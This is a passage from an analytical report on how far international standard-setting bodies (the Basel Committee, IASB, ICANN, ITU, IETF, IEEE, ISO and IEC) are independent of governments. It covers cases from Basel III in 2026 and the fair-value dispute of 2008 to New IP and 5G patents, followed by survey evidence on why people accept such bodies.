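| Trading risks with little price data | Full penalty | Smaller penalty | Lower |
| Securitisations (bundles of loans sold to investors) | Favourable treatment only for simple, transparent ones | Favourable treatment for all | Lower |
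| Loans to sound companies without listed securities | 100% of their value, where regulators cannot use credit ratings | 65% of their value | Lower |
| Credit risk | Large banks may use their own models | No use of such models | Higher |

A single condition can greatly change how much capital a bank needs. With a minimum capital ratio of 8%, a $100 million loan to an unlisted company requires $8 million of capital at a 100% risk weight and $5.2 million at a 65% weight. Bowman argued in defence that American law forbids regulators to rely on credit ratings, which many other countries use to identify sound borrowers.

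The missing output floor may matter less in the United States than Barr's criticism suggests. Suppose the standard formulas give a bank $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets, of which trading accounts for $150 billion. If the bank's models halved the trading figure, the total would still be $925 billion, far above the floor of $725 billion. With credit models gone, the floor could affect only a bank where trading made up more than 27.5% of the total under the standard formulas. Barr's concern that foreign regulators will also drop the floor is more serious, because many of their banks still use credit models.

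Most of the fall in requirements has little to do with departures from Basel. American regulators calculate the surcharge on the largest banks by both the Basel method and a stricter method of their own, and apply the higher result. The proposal would relax the American method. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026), staff said that even with all the adjustments, the Basel III proposal would be more demanding overall than the Basel standards.

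Barr and the staff can both be right, since Barr counted provisions and the staff judged the total. The Basel Committee's practice is closer to Barr's approach. Its peer reviewers grade each part of a country's rules and do not normally let extra strictness in one area make up for a shortfall in another. They would probably mark down the American trading rules, as they did European rules in 2014.

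The Board's discussion suggests that the Basel text had limited influence. Staff judged whether the new requirements were high enough mainly by comparing them with American levels in 2019. Bowman argued that regulators should ask whether a choice is reasonable for American institutions, not whether it matches the international standard. Bowman added that American participation would be questionable if the committee demanded "blind adherence". The committee has never demanded that, so the remark was hardly a threat to leave, but it was a reminder that the United States could do so.

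Staff estimated the total cut across the banking system at about $117 billion, a little under 6% of its core capital, counting the whole package, the stress-test changes and an earlier change to leverage rules. They expected any increase in bank failures to be immaterial. *Courting Crisis*, published by Money and Banking, argues that the proposals would substantially weaken the rules for the largest banks.

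The Federal Reserve (2026) completed the stress-test changes on 30 September. Bowman has since testified that the capital rules are nearly ready, EconoTimes reported on 1 December in *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The Board has scheduled its vote on the final versions for 10 December 2026 (Gayed, 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*), nine years after regulators agreed the text in Basel.

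### Who can dismiss a bank regulator

Regulators who make unpopular agreements abroad need some protection from their own government. In the United States, that protection used to come from laws that let the president remove the heads of certain agencies only for cause, such as misconduct. The Supreme Court struck down most of it on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The court voted six to three to overturn a 1935 precedent and held that presidents may dismiss the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey's Executor Overturned* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as an exception, perhaps the only one.

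The exception comes from *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day. Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. In a five-to-four decision, the Court upheld the governors' protection from removal without cause and ruled that Cook was entitled to notice and a hearing. It did not decide whether Trump had sufficient cause. As the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains, the majority relied on the early history of American national banks and on the founders' wish to protect monetary policy from political interference.

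That reasoning fits interest rates better than bank capital. In a dissent quoted by Talking Points Memo, Justice Amy Coney Barrett pointed out that under *Slaughter* an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties. A regulator that orders a bank to hold more capital seems to do that. The law firm Jones Day (2026) considers it an open question how much executive power the Federal Reserve may use while its governors keep their protection from removal. In *What comes next for the Fed's regulatory independence?*, Campbell (2026) expects the discrepancy between the rulings to invite challenges to the Fed's oversight of banks. The White House had already made this distinction in February 2025, when an executive order extended presidential supervision to the Fed's regulation of banks but not to its monetary policy.

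Four American institutions sit on the Basel Committee: the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. After *Slaughter*, the heads of the FDIC and the Comptroller's office have no protection from dismissal, so they could lose their jobs for keeping their promise to put global stability ahead of purely national interests.

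The March proposal came three months before the rulings, so they did not cause it. Trump changed the policy by appointing a different vice chair, as any president may when the post falls vacant. Protection from dismissal slows the replacement of regulators and lets dissenters such as Barr stay, but it does not stop a majority from taking a different view.

Central banks also don't seem to need legal independence at home to reach agreement in Basel. When the committee adopted the 1988 accord, the central banks of Britain, France and Japan were all legally subordinate to their governments, and they gained independence only in the 1990s. China's central bank, a current member, answers to the country's cabinet. Governments probably gave these officials room because few ministers wanted to argue about risk weights. Officials can lose this freedom once a minister does want to argue, as Schröder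 did, whereas if a statute protects them, the government at least has to go to court.

### The IASB in October 2008

European governments forced the IASB to change a standard within days, even though a private foundation runs the board and it is formally more independent of governments than the Basel Committee.

The dispute concerned fair value, the practice of recording an asset at its current market price. Under the international rules of the time, banks that held securities for trading had to count every fall in price as a loss, and could not move those securities into a category where this requirement didn't apply. American rules allowed such moves in rare circumstances. As prices collapsed in the autumn of 2008, European banks and finance ministers complained that this difference put European banks at a disadvantage.

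The European Union had leverage because international accounting standards become law there only when the EU adopts them. It had already removed parts of the same standard in 2004, and the European Commission was preparing to remove more. On 13 October the IASB allowed companies to reclassify some assets, backdated the change to 1 July, and skipped its usual public consultation. The EU adopted the amendment two days later.

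Backdating made the change especially valuable. Suppose a bank held bonds whose value fell from €95 million on 1 July to €80 million on 30 September. Under the old rules it would report a loss of €15 million for the quarter. After reclassification it could carry the bonds at €95 million, unless it judged that the borrowers were unlikely to repay. Deutsche Bank avoided €845 million in write-downs by reclassifying assets, which allowed it to report a pre-tax profit of €93 million for that quarter instead of a loss.

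The IASB gave way because its standards lose much of their value when countries alter them. Investors use the standards to compare companies across borders, and a separate European version would have ended that comparison for the largest group of companies using them. The Basel Committee could accept Europe's exemption for derivatives because its standards are minimums, which are still useful with exceptions.

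Private status did not protect the US Financial Accounting Standards Board from political pressure either. At a hearing in March 2009, members of Congress threatened to legislate unless the board relaxed its fair-value rules, and it did so three weeks later.

The IASB later recovered some of its freedom. In November 2009 it published the first part of a replacement standard. The EU declined to adopt that part, but the IASB kept it, and the EU accepted the completed standard in 2016. By then the public authorities on the Monitoring Board, created in 2009, also had a regular way to question the foundation's trustees.

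The United States has leverage over the IASB even though American companies follow American rules. Since 2007 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has accepted foreign companies' accounts under the IASB's standards without requiring a reconciliation to American ones. In September 2025 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said that the SEC might have to review this decision if the IASB lacked full and stable funding. He also wanted the IASB's parent foundation to put financial accounting ahead of the sustainability standards that a sister board writes. The foundation is already short of money, so it can hardly ignore the warning. Although Atkins asked for a better-funded board, a government that links market access to a body's budget can also influence that body's priorities.

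### What protected the standards

The Basel standards have probably stayed intact mainly because governments can depart from them. A government that dislikes a provision can weaken it at home, as the EU did with derivatives, so it has less need to change the international text. This protects the text more than its effect on banks. The 2017 text is unchanged, but nine years later the United States has still not applied it.

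Technical difficulty and closed meetings mostly delayed political involvement until the costs of a standard became clear. Schröder objected once German companies had worked out how Basel II would affect their loans. American opposition grew after a trial put the fall in capital at 15.5%, and again after regulators estimated a 19% rise. The protection that Lall found in complexity seems to extend to regulators, but only until someone calculates a standard's effects.

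Banks' need to operate abroad has given countries a more lasting reason to adopt international standards. A foreign regulator that distrusts a bank's home rules can impose extra requirements or refuse it a licence. Barr argued that the United States should adopt Basel III so that foreign regulators would consider American banks' standards strong enough. The same pressure helped bring Japan into the 1988 accord. It works less well against the United States, since few regulators could realistically shut American banks out.

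The importance of these bodies' work has not kept governments from intervening in it. Financial stability mattered more in the autumn of 2008 than at any time since the Basel Committee was founded, and governments responded by rewriting an accounting standard and setting the committee a deadline. If recognition of a public good were enough to protect these bodies, the protection should have been strongest then. The test is imperfect, because the crisis also raised the stakes for each country's own banks.

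## Case histories from internet, telecommunications and industrial standards

Governments have little room to agree to a network standard internationally and then depart from it at home. If a country changes the format of internet addresses, nobody abroad can reach its computers, whereas foreigners can still deal with the banks of a country that weakens a Basel rule. Network standards are the closest real example of the matching game, where any common rule will do. But the organisations that write them also write standards that carry patents or suit one country's manufacturers, and governments care a great deal about which of those succeed.

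### Four ways to make a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish standards on subjects ranging from screw threads to encryption. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), founded in 1865 and now a UN agency, allocates radio frequencies and satellite orbits by treaty and issues voluntary standards for telecommunications. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains the protocols that computers use to exchange data. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit corporation in California, coordinates domain names and addresses so that no two holders have the same one.

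| Body | Who takes part | How it decides | Who pays | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | One national standards institute per country, which sends experts, many of them from companies | Consensus in committee, then a ballot of institutes | Institutes, through subscriptions, and buyers of standards | More than a third of participating institutes, or more than a quarter of all that vote |
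| ITU | 194 governments, plus about 900 companies, universities and other groups without a vote in its elections | Usually consensus, with one vote per government in elections | Governments, which choose how much to contribute, and fee-paying companies | Any government, for standards with policy implications |
| IETF | Any individual | Rough consensus, as judged by the chairs of working groups | Meeting participants, sponsors and the non-profit Internet Society | Anyone with a serious technical objection that nobody has answered |
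| ICANN | Internet companies, engineers, users and governments, in separate groups | Board vote, usually on policies the groups have developed | Companies that run or sell domain names | The board, or several of the groups acting together |

National institutes can be private, like the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), or part of the government, like China's. A company that wants a particular ISO standard can work through many of them at once. In September 2007, Microsoft's document format failed an ISO and IEC ballot. It had the support of 17 of the 32 participating institutes (53%, short of the required two-thirds), and 18 of all 69 votes were negative (26%, above the limit of a quarter). After revisions it passed in March 2008, with 24 of 32 participating institutes in favour and 10 of all 71 votes against. Microsoft's business partners had joined several national committees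 shortly before the first ballot, and Sweden's institute annulled its own vote because one participant had voted more than once. Governments had little to do with the dispute, but it is evidence of how firms can influence a body that governments leave alone.

The ITU formally consults governments on standards with policy implications, and approves them only if no delegation at the final meeting opposes them. The record of a July 2026 meeting lists a draft that went through this consultation and was not approved (ITU, 2026). Governments can also refuse to sign a treaty they dislike. In Dubai in 2012, 89 governments signed revised telecommunications regulations, but 55 others, including the United States and most of Europe, declined, largely because of provisions that touched on the internet. Those 55 continued to follow the 1988 version.

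The IETF has no members and takes no formal votes. The chairs of a working group ask whether each technical objection has received a proper answer. Under the organisation's guidance, a hundred people in favour and five against may not amount to rough consensus, so packing a meeting with supporters is of limited use. Large equipment makers and internet companies still have an advantage, because they can pay staff to spend years on a protocol.

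### ICANN and its American supervisor

ICANN manages the contents of the root zone, the master list computers use to find .com, .ru and every other top-level domain. Until 2016 it did this under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, which authorised each change to the list.

The department rarely interfered openly, but ICANN knew it could. In August 2005, after American conservative groups campaigned against a proposed .xxx domain for pornography, the department asked ICANN to delay its decision. Several other governments also objected. ICANN's board had been moving towards approval, but it turned the domain down. It accepted the domain only in 2011, after an independent review panel criticised the refusal. It is hard to tell how much the contract influenced the board, which could have had its own doubts.

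Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013 made the arrangement harder to defend abroad. In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up its role, on condition that no government or intergovernmental organisation took its place. This allowed the United States to stop supervising ICANN while keeping it away from the ITU, where Russia and China wanted more authority over the internet. ICANN's community spent two years on new rules that allow its constituent groups, acting together, to reject a budget or remove the board. Governments advise ICANN through their own committee, and the board can reject even their unanimous advice if 60% of board members agree.

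Republican senators tried to stop the handover, and four states sued. A federal judge in Texas refused to block it, and the contract lapsed at the end of September 2016. Alexander (2026) writes in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* that the handover defused the charge that Washington controlled the internet. Alexander was the senior career official in charge of the transition and so is not neutral, but ICANN has since joined the ITU's development sector, which would have been awkward for both sides before 2016.

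Ending the federal contract removed only one of the ways in which American authorities could influence ICANN, which is still a Californian corporation. It is subject to American sanctions law and to the California attorney general's authority over charities and other non-profits. In April 2020 the attorney general wrote to ICANN urging it to reject a private equity firm's purchase of the company that runs .org, and the board did so two weeks later. Charities and internet users had also objected strongly, so the letter may not have decided the matter.

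### Ukraine's request

On 28 February 2022, four days after the Russian invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wrote to ICANN asking for "strict sanctions" against Russia. According to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine's request to cut Russia off*, Ukraine wanted ICANN to revoke the domains .ru, .рф and .su, arrange for the security certificates of websites under them to be revoked, and shut down the root servers in Russia. Ukraine also asked RIPE NCC, the registry that assigns internet addresses in Europe, to withdraw Russian addresses.

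ICANN refused Ukraine's request within days. Its chief executive, Göran Marby, replied that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority" (quoted in Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine's Big Ask*) and that its purpose was to keep the internet working. *ICANN Response* (Curran, 2022) noted at the time that RIPE NCC also maintained its neutrality.

Much of what Ukraine asked for was outside ICANN's control. Neylon (2022), in *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains*, points out that independent organisations operate the root servers and that ICANN has no power over certificates. However, ICANN does handle changes to the root zone, which removing .ru would have required. Its policies gave it no procedure for disconnecting a national domain on its own initiative, but policies can change, so the refusal was partly a decision about what kind of organisation ICANN should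 be.

ICANN also had a practical reason to refuse. If it had disconnected one country for political reasons, every government with powerful enemies would have had to plan for the same treatment. Russia had already provided for a national domain name system in a 2019 law. Other countries could have built their own root zones, and the same web address might then have led to different sites in different countries.

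The episode is good evidence that ICANN can resist a sympathetic government in an emergency, but poor evidence that it is independent of the United States, because Washington did not back the request. In April 2022 the US Treasury issued a licence that let many telecommunications and internet services with Russia continue despite sanctions, partly so that Russians could still get outside news. ICANN has not yet had to refuse a similar demand from the US government.

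### Huawei's New IP

In September 2019 Huawei proposed that the ITU begin work on a new set of network protocols called New IP. NANOG's *Proposals at ITU-T for Internet Evolution Raise Serious Concerns* names the operators China Mobile and China Unicom and the research institute CAICT as supporters. Both operators are state-owned, and CAICT belongs to China's industry ministry. Huawei argued that the existing protocols could not handle satellites, billions of small devices, or uses that need very short delays, such as holographic calls. Critics feared that the design would give network operators, and through them governments, more control over individual connections.

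The choice of the ITU mattered as much as the proposal's technical content. As part of a national delegation there, engineers speak with the authority of a government, whereas at the IETF they would have had to persuade other engineers by answering each objection. Six months later, nobody had submitted the proposal to the IETF.

The ITU asked the IETF for comments, and the IETF's *Response to "LS on New IP, Shaping Future Network"* (2020) went through the case point by point:

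1. The proposals assumed that the current network suits only telephones and computers, yet it already connected billions of other devices.
2. The IETF had published advice on sending internet traffic over satellites in 1999.
3. Physics limits the shortest delays. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond can come from at most 100 kilometres away, whatever protocol the network uses.
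4. Separate address systems would need translators between them, which would add delay and new ways to fail. This contradicted the proposals' own aim of avoiding isolated networks.

The IETF added in its reply that it kept copyright and change control over the internet protocol, and asked the ITU not to accept changes to it before the IETF had discussed them. The IETF was asserting its authority over the protocol as well as making a technical argument, and it had an obvious interest in finding a rival's project unnecessary. But ETNO, which represents the European telecommunications operators that would have bought and run the equipment, also said that nobody had yet shown a need for New IP and that moving the work to the ITU would duplicate what the IETF already did.

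The ITU did not adopt the project, although its secretary-general throughout the dispute was Houlin Zhao of China, the sponsoring country. A country can therefore have one of its nationals in the top post and still fail to get a standard adopted. Zhao had no vote on standards. Even if the ITU had approved the project, the resulting standard would have been voluntary, and manufacturers elsewhere could have ignored it.

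The IETF has also refused requirements that Western governments wanted. A 1994 US law obliged telephone companies to make their networks easy to wiretap. The IETF then debated whether its own protocols should support wiretapping, and in 2000 decided not to consider such requirements when writing standards. The decision did little to hinder the police. In 2004 Cisco, a leading maker of network equipment, published its own design for lawful interception, and governments could require operators to use such products.

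### What a shared network protects

Leaving is unattractive, as a simple calculation shows. If every internet user values reaching every other user equally, and a country with a share *s* of the world's users switches to an incompatible protocol, each of its users loses a fraction 1 − *s* of their possible contacts, while each user elsewhere loses *s*. China has nearly a fifth of the world's internet users, so a Chinese user would lose about 80% of contacts and a foreign user about 20%. The total loss is the same on each side, *s*(1 − *s*), or about 16% of the network's original value.

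For a country with 1% of users, the loss per head is 99%, so small countries have practically no outside option, and large countries have a poor one. The calculation exaggerates the loss, because most people mainly use sites in their own language, and translators between protocols could restore some connections. The loss explains why a government might prefer to move the whole world to a new protocol, as New IP would have done, instead of adopting one alone.

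Governments also have reason to leave the protocols alone because they can control their citizens' internet access without changing them. China filters foreign websites, and other countries order operators to shut down mobile data during protests, using equipment that follows the standard protocols. Internet protocols do not allow the national exceptions that help protect the Basel text, but governments can still decide their own policies on censorship and surveillance. The IETF might have much less protection from political interference if it tried to write rules about what governments may block.

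### Elections at the telecommunication union

In 2022 the contest to lead the ITU became a proxy for the disputes over internet governance and the war in Ukraine. The United States nominated Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who already ran the union's development bureau, and Russia nominated Rashid Ismailov, a former deputy communications minister. A year earlier, Russia and China had jointly called for the ITU to have a larger role in governing the internet. Reuters described the vote as a test of how many countries still sided with Russia.

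According to the ITU (2022), Bogdan-Martin won by 139 votes to 25, or 85% of the votes for a candidate. The winner of the previous contested election, in 2006, received 61%. The ballot was secret, so governments could vote against either great power without much risk of retaliation. We cannot tell from the margin how many governments based their vote on the internet, on Ukraine, or simply on the candidates' experience.

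At the next conference, in Doha in November 2026, Bogdan-Martin stood unopposed for the top post this time and received 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. The contest for deputy was closer, and Adel Darwish of Bahrain won it in the third round, The Peninsula (2026) reported. Members chose candidates from Japan, France and Estonia to lead the three bureaus. The United States and China both won seats on the Council, which controls the budget between conferences, and on the twelve-member board that interprets the radio treaty. Russia won a seat on neither. Alexander takes the results as a sign that the open battles over internet governance are fading.

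That may be too optimistic. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that governments came to Doha with proposals on internet addresses, domain name security and payments between networks. Some wanted to reopen the telecommunications regulations that had divided the 2012 conference, while others wanted to stop reviewing them. The ITU's closing announcement did not explain how governments settled these points, and only authorised users can read the provisional text. Of the 194 members, 179 attended and 158 signed.

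The United States also tried to narrow the union's work. Two months earlier, President Trump had rejected international regulation of AI in a speech to the UN General Assembly. According to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*, an American proposal for Doha would have barred ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics, and replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the union's 2022 AI resolution. The conference did agree to advance AI standards for security and interoperability. A government can thus support a body's leader and still try to keep the body out of a field where the government wants to act freely.

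Elections at the International Telecommunication Union are political, with governments nominating the candidates, campaigning for them for years and treating wins as national victories. But the union kept assigning frequencies and orbital slots during these contests, because Russia, China and the United States would all suffer if their satellites interfered with each other.

### Export controls and the engineers

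The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which develops the Wi-Fi standards and publishes many technical journals, has members in about 160 countries but is a New York corporation. On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on its Entity List, which meant that American companies needed a licence to send them many kinds of goods, software and technical information. An email or a conversation can count as an export under these rules, and violations can lead to prison.

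Six days later the IEEE issued guidance that stopped Huawei employees from editing or reviewing papers, since editors and reviewers handle unpublished material. Chinese scientists protested, and some resigned from IEEE editorial boards. The IEEE asked the US government what the rules covered, and lifted the restriction on 2 June. In *A message from the IEEE President*, Moura (2019) told members that the first guidance was meant to protect volunteers from legal penalties. SCMP (2019) attributed the reversal to both the backlash and the government's clarification.

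The IEEE complied with US government policy before the government asked it to do anything. The protests gave it a reason to seek permission, but it still needed that permission from the US government. Its revised guidance, IEEE (2019), also kept some limits. Huawei staff could join technical email lists only if the lists were open or had public archives, because American law exempts information that anyone can obtain. Export controls therefore restrict an organisation less if it works in public, as the IETF does by publishing its discussions.

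The controls also hurt the United States. Lawyers at American companies were unsure whether engineers were allowed to discuss technical proposals with Huawei staff in the room. Some companies told their engineers to hold back, while Huawei's continued to take part. In June 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* let American firms share certain technology with Huawei for standards work, on the grounds that US technological leadership depended on their taking part. The exemption did not cover software or other listed companies until September 2022, when the bureau's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* extended it to both. CSIS's *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities* says that the change followed complaints from industry.

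In this case, the value of a common standard did restrain a great power. The United States kept Huawei on the list and continued to cut off its supply of advanced chips, but made an exception for standards committees because American firms would have lost influence by staying out of them. Concern for the committees' independence played little part in the decision. The foundation behind RISC-V, an open design for computer processors, moved from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 to reassure members worried about American trade rules.

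### Patents and home markets

Internet protocols are mostly free to use, so few companies collect money when the IETF chooses one design over another. Mobile telephone standards, by contrast, contain thousands of patented techniques, and anyone who makes a compatible phone needs licences for them. Patent holders normally promise to license on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, but the standards bodies do not set the price. In 2021 Huawei announced that it would charge royalties of at most $2.50 per 5G phone. At that maximum, royalties on 400 million phones a year would come to $1 billion.

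In November 2016, engineers in 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile standards, had to choose how 5G phones would correct errors in transmission. Qualcomm and many other firms favoured a family of codes called LDPC. Huawei favoured polar codes, which a Turkish professor had invented and Huawei had spent heavily to develop. The engineers chose LDPC for the channels that carry users' data and polar codes for those that carry control signals. Each method had technical strengths in its role, but the split also gave both camps something, much as a neutral body might alternate between standards X and Y in the rival-standards game.

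Companies did not simply vote by nationality. Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, supported LDPC at an earlier meeting, when it had its own patents to consider, and later backed Huawei on the control channels. In 2018 Chinese internet users accused Lenovo of betraying the country, and its founder publicly defended the decision. A firm that has faced such accusations will probably consider public opinion at home before its next vote, even if no official contacts it.

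A large home market gives a government another way to influence a standard. In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there must use WAPI, its own security standard for Wi-Fi. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with one of a few Chinese companies that held the details of its encryption. Three US cabinet members wrote to Beijing in protest, and in 2004 China postponed the rule. It then submitted WAPI to ISO and IEC, whose members rejected it in 2006 and approved the IEEE's alternative. China still got much of what it wanted through its home market, because its regulators expected Wi-Fi phones to support WAPI, and from about 2009 foreign manufacturers sold phones there that could use both standards.

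When a standards body doesn't set the royalties for patents used in a standard, governments can continue to dispute them elsewhere. In January 2025 the European Union complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that Chinese courts were setting worldwide royalty rates for European companies' patents without the owners' consent. The courts' decisions affect how much each country's firms earn from a standard, but they don't require a committee to reopen the standard's text.

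### Rivalry in ISO and IEC

WTO members must generally base their technical regulations on any relevant international standards, which makes ISO and IEC standards more valuable. An industry whose national design becomes the international standard can avoid redesigning its products. Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli's survey of firms suggests that countries with a well-coordinated national standards system have an advantage in shaping international standards over the United States, whose system is more fragmented.

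China has tried to build such a system. Some of its cities pay companies that lead work on an international standard. The US-China Business Council found that the number of ISO committees and subcommittees with a Chinese secretariat rose 73% between 2011 and 2020, and that the number at IEC rose 67% between 2012 and 2020. Both rises started from a low base, and in 2020 Germany and the United States still provided more ISO secretariats than China did. The number of secretariats is also a weak measure of influence. A secretariat organises meetings and circulates drafts, is supposed to act neutrally, and may serve a committee unknown to foreign ministries. Riccardo Nanni, a scholar of internet governance, interviewed experts on mobile internet standards and concluded that Chinese companies had largely joined the existing industry-led system instead of trying to replace it.

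Better evidence comes from cases in which a government's wishes are known in advance. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wanted ISO and IEC to standardise Simon and Speck, two encryption methods it had designed for small devices. Leaked documents had already strengthened suspicions that the agency had planted a weakness in a random-number generator that ISO and IEC standardised in 2005. Experts from several countries, including the US allies Germany, Japan and Israel, questioned the agency's motives. The NSA offered to drop the weaker versions, but the committee abandoned both methods in 2018. A separate committee accepted them for radio tags. The first committee decided against a powerful government in that government's own area of expertise because other experts no longer trusted its technical advice.

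ISO and IEC created a joint committee on AI, SC 42, in 2017. ANSI provides its secretariat. Its first chair, Wael William Diab, worked for Huawei at the time, and the committee first met in Beijing in April 2018. These facts are weak evidence about the standards that followed. An observer could cite the secretariat as proof of American control, or the chair and venue as proof of Chinese control.

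The committee's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems by assigning responsibility, assessing risks and effects on people, keeping records and correcting problems. Auditors can certify that a company follows these procedures. The standard does not set a maximum level of risk, ban any use or limit how capable a system may be, so an American developer and a Chinese one can both comply without changing what they build. That probably helped the committee to agree while relations between the two countries deteriorated. The European Union's AI Act imposes more specific duties on companies. Because 42001 did not cover these, European standards bodies began writing their own quality-management standard for the Act.

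## Surveys and experiments on why these bodies are accepted

AI developers can carry on much as before under a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, so nobody has much reason to object to it. The lack of protest is therefore weak evidence that people think ISO and IEC have a right to make rules. People may accept an international body because it gets results or decides fairly, but they may also leave it alone because they have never heard of it. Eurasia Group's argument depends on people accepting these bodies for their results, since the group assumes that everyone recognises the public good they provide.

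### Experiments on procedures and results

*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports an online experiment on where this acceptance comes from, conducted in late 2016 with 5,721 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Most participants read one randomly chosen favourable sentence about an organisation's procedures or results, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. They did this for the UN's work on armed conflict, its work on climate change, and the IMF's work on financial crises.

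Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023) give the exact wording for the IMF in *Communication about Procedure and Performance*. The table paraphrases that wording and shows the average effect across all three subjects.

| What respondents read (IMF version) | Type | Average rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Its actions strengthen democracy in affected countries | Result | 0.53 |
| It responds to financial crises on time | Procedure | 0.46 |
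| It holds its meetings about crises in public | Procedure | 0.43 |
| Its actions benefit everyone equally | Result | 0.38 |
| Its actions are effective | Result | 0.37 |
| All countries have an equal say in its decisions | Procedure | 0.26 |

All six effects are statistically significant. Sentences about results raised confidence by an average of 0.43 points and sentences about procedures by 0.38, so neither is clearly more important. Dellmuth and colleagues count a timely response as a good procedure, but many respondents probably saw it as a result. Counting it as a result lowers the average for procedures to 0.34 and leaves the average for results at 0.43.

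The claims closest to Eurasia Group's argument are that an organisation's actions are effective and that they benefit everyone equally. Both raised confidence, but less than the claims about democracy, speed and open meetings did. People seem to care whether a body gets results, but no more than they care about several other things.

The control group read nothing, so any friendly sentence might have raised confidence. Dellmuth and Tallberg reply that such an effect should appear for every organisation, and it did not. Five of the six sentences significantly raised confidence in the IMF. The exception was the claim about an equal say, which is untrue of the IMF, as some respondents may have known. Only the sentences about open meetings and stronger democracy had a significant effect on confidence in the UN's work on conflict, and none did for its work on climate change. Dellmuth and Tallberg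 also asked about regional organisations such as the European Union and found no significant effects, perhaps because respondents in only one country answered about each.

The climate result may arise because people value the UN's climate work for its purpose, so details about procedures and results add little. That would support the idea that a recognised public good protects a body. But it would also imply that people find the IMF's purpose more open to dispute, and the IMF is one of the three institutions on which Eurasia Group built its case.

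Even the largest effect is about half a point on an 11-point scale. Dellmuth and colleagues expect repeated exposure to have a larger effect than a single sentence. Outside an experiment, though, people also hear from a body's critics, and psychologists have found that negative information affects opinions more than positive information does.

### Confidence among elites and the public

Two coordinated surveys between 2017 and 2019 measured how much confidence citizens and elites in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States had in six well-known international organisations, including the IMF and the World Bank. The elites were 599 leading figures in government, political parties, business, the media, research and civil society. On a scale from 0 (no confidence at all) to 3 (a great deal), citizens averaged 1.4 and elites 1.8.

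Elites also had 0.4 points more confidence than citizens in their own national governments, so the gap may have more to do with trust in institutions generally than with international bodies. It was widest for senior bureaucrats, at 0.6 points, and narrowest for leaders of civil society groups, at 0.2. In the Philippines, citizens had slightly more confidence than elites. The elite sample was not random, so these figures may not apply to elites in general.

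Researchers choose famous organisations for such surveys because people can't meaningfully report confidence in a body they don't know. Even then, Dellmuth and colleagues assume that most people have heard of the organisations but know little about how they work. The Basel Committee and the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) are much more obscure. The political scientists Leon Lindberg and Stuart Scheingold used the term "permissive consensus" for a public that supports the broad aims of cooperation but takes little interest in how it works. Obscurity probably explains public acceptance of most technical bodies better than good results or fair procedures do. A body can easily lose that obscurity, as the Basel Committee did when German companies learned what its draft would cost them.

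There is little sign that a general loss of public confidence has caused governments' disputes over these bodies. *Legitimacy and Communication in Global Governance* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2023) found that confidence varied between countries, organisations and years, but had not steadily declined.

### Who gains influence in private standard-setting

Firms have better reason than voters to follow the bodies that write technical standards. For *The New Global Rulers*, Büthe and Mattli surveyed more than 2,000 firms and conducted over 200 interviews to study the IASB, ISO and IEC. They argue that governments delegate to these private bodies partly because common rules bring economic benefits, and partly because government regulators are short of expertise and resources.

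*The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) describes private rule-making as highly political but says that "states play little role in this process". Conflicts are common, especially between American and European interests. Influence depends on learning about a proposal early and presenting a united national position, which is easier in some countries than in others.

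The United States has one main accounting standard-setter but hundreds of organisations that write product standards, often in competition. Most European countries have a single national institute for product standards. American firms should therefore have an advantage at the IASB and a disadvantage at ISO and IEC. *The Politics of Nuts and Bolts—and Nanotechnology*, Büthe and Mattli's chapter on product standards, applies the same reasoning to ISO and IEC. If they are right, market size alone cannot explain which countries' firms get the standards they want, because the United States has a huge market in both fields.

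Firms' own reports are an imperfect measure of their influence, and a survey of ordinary standard-setting is weak evidence about emergencies such as October 2008, when European governments played a large role at the IASB. Still, the survey helps explain why private bodies can keep industry's support even when they don't keep politics out. Firms that expect to influence a standard have a reason to work through the body that writes it, and they may prefer that body to a regulator they cannot influence.

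### Openness in seven networks of regulators

A body that is independent of governments could still be open to everyone else. *Democratic governance and transgovernmental networks* (Freyburg, Krizic and colleagues, 2017) scored the written rules of seven networks of regulators for banking, competition and environmental law on ten features, including consultation, access to documents, accountability and outside evaluation. The European Banking Authority scored high overall, while the other six, including the Basel Committee, scored medium.

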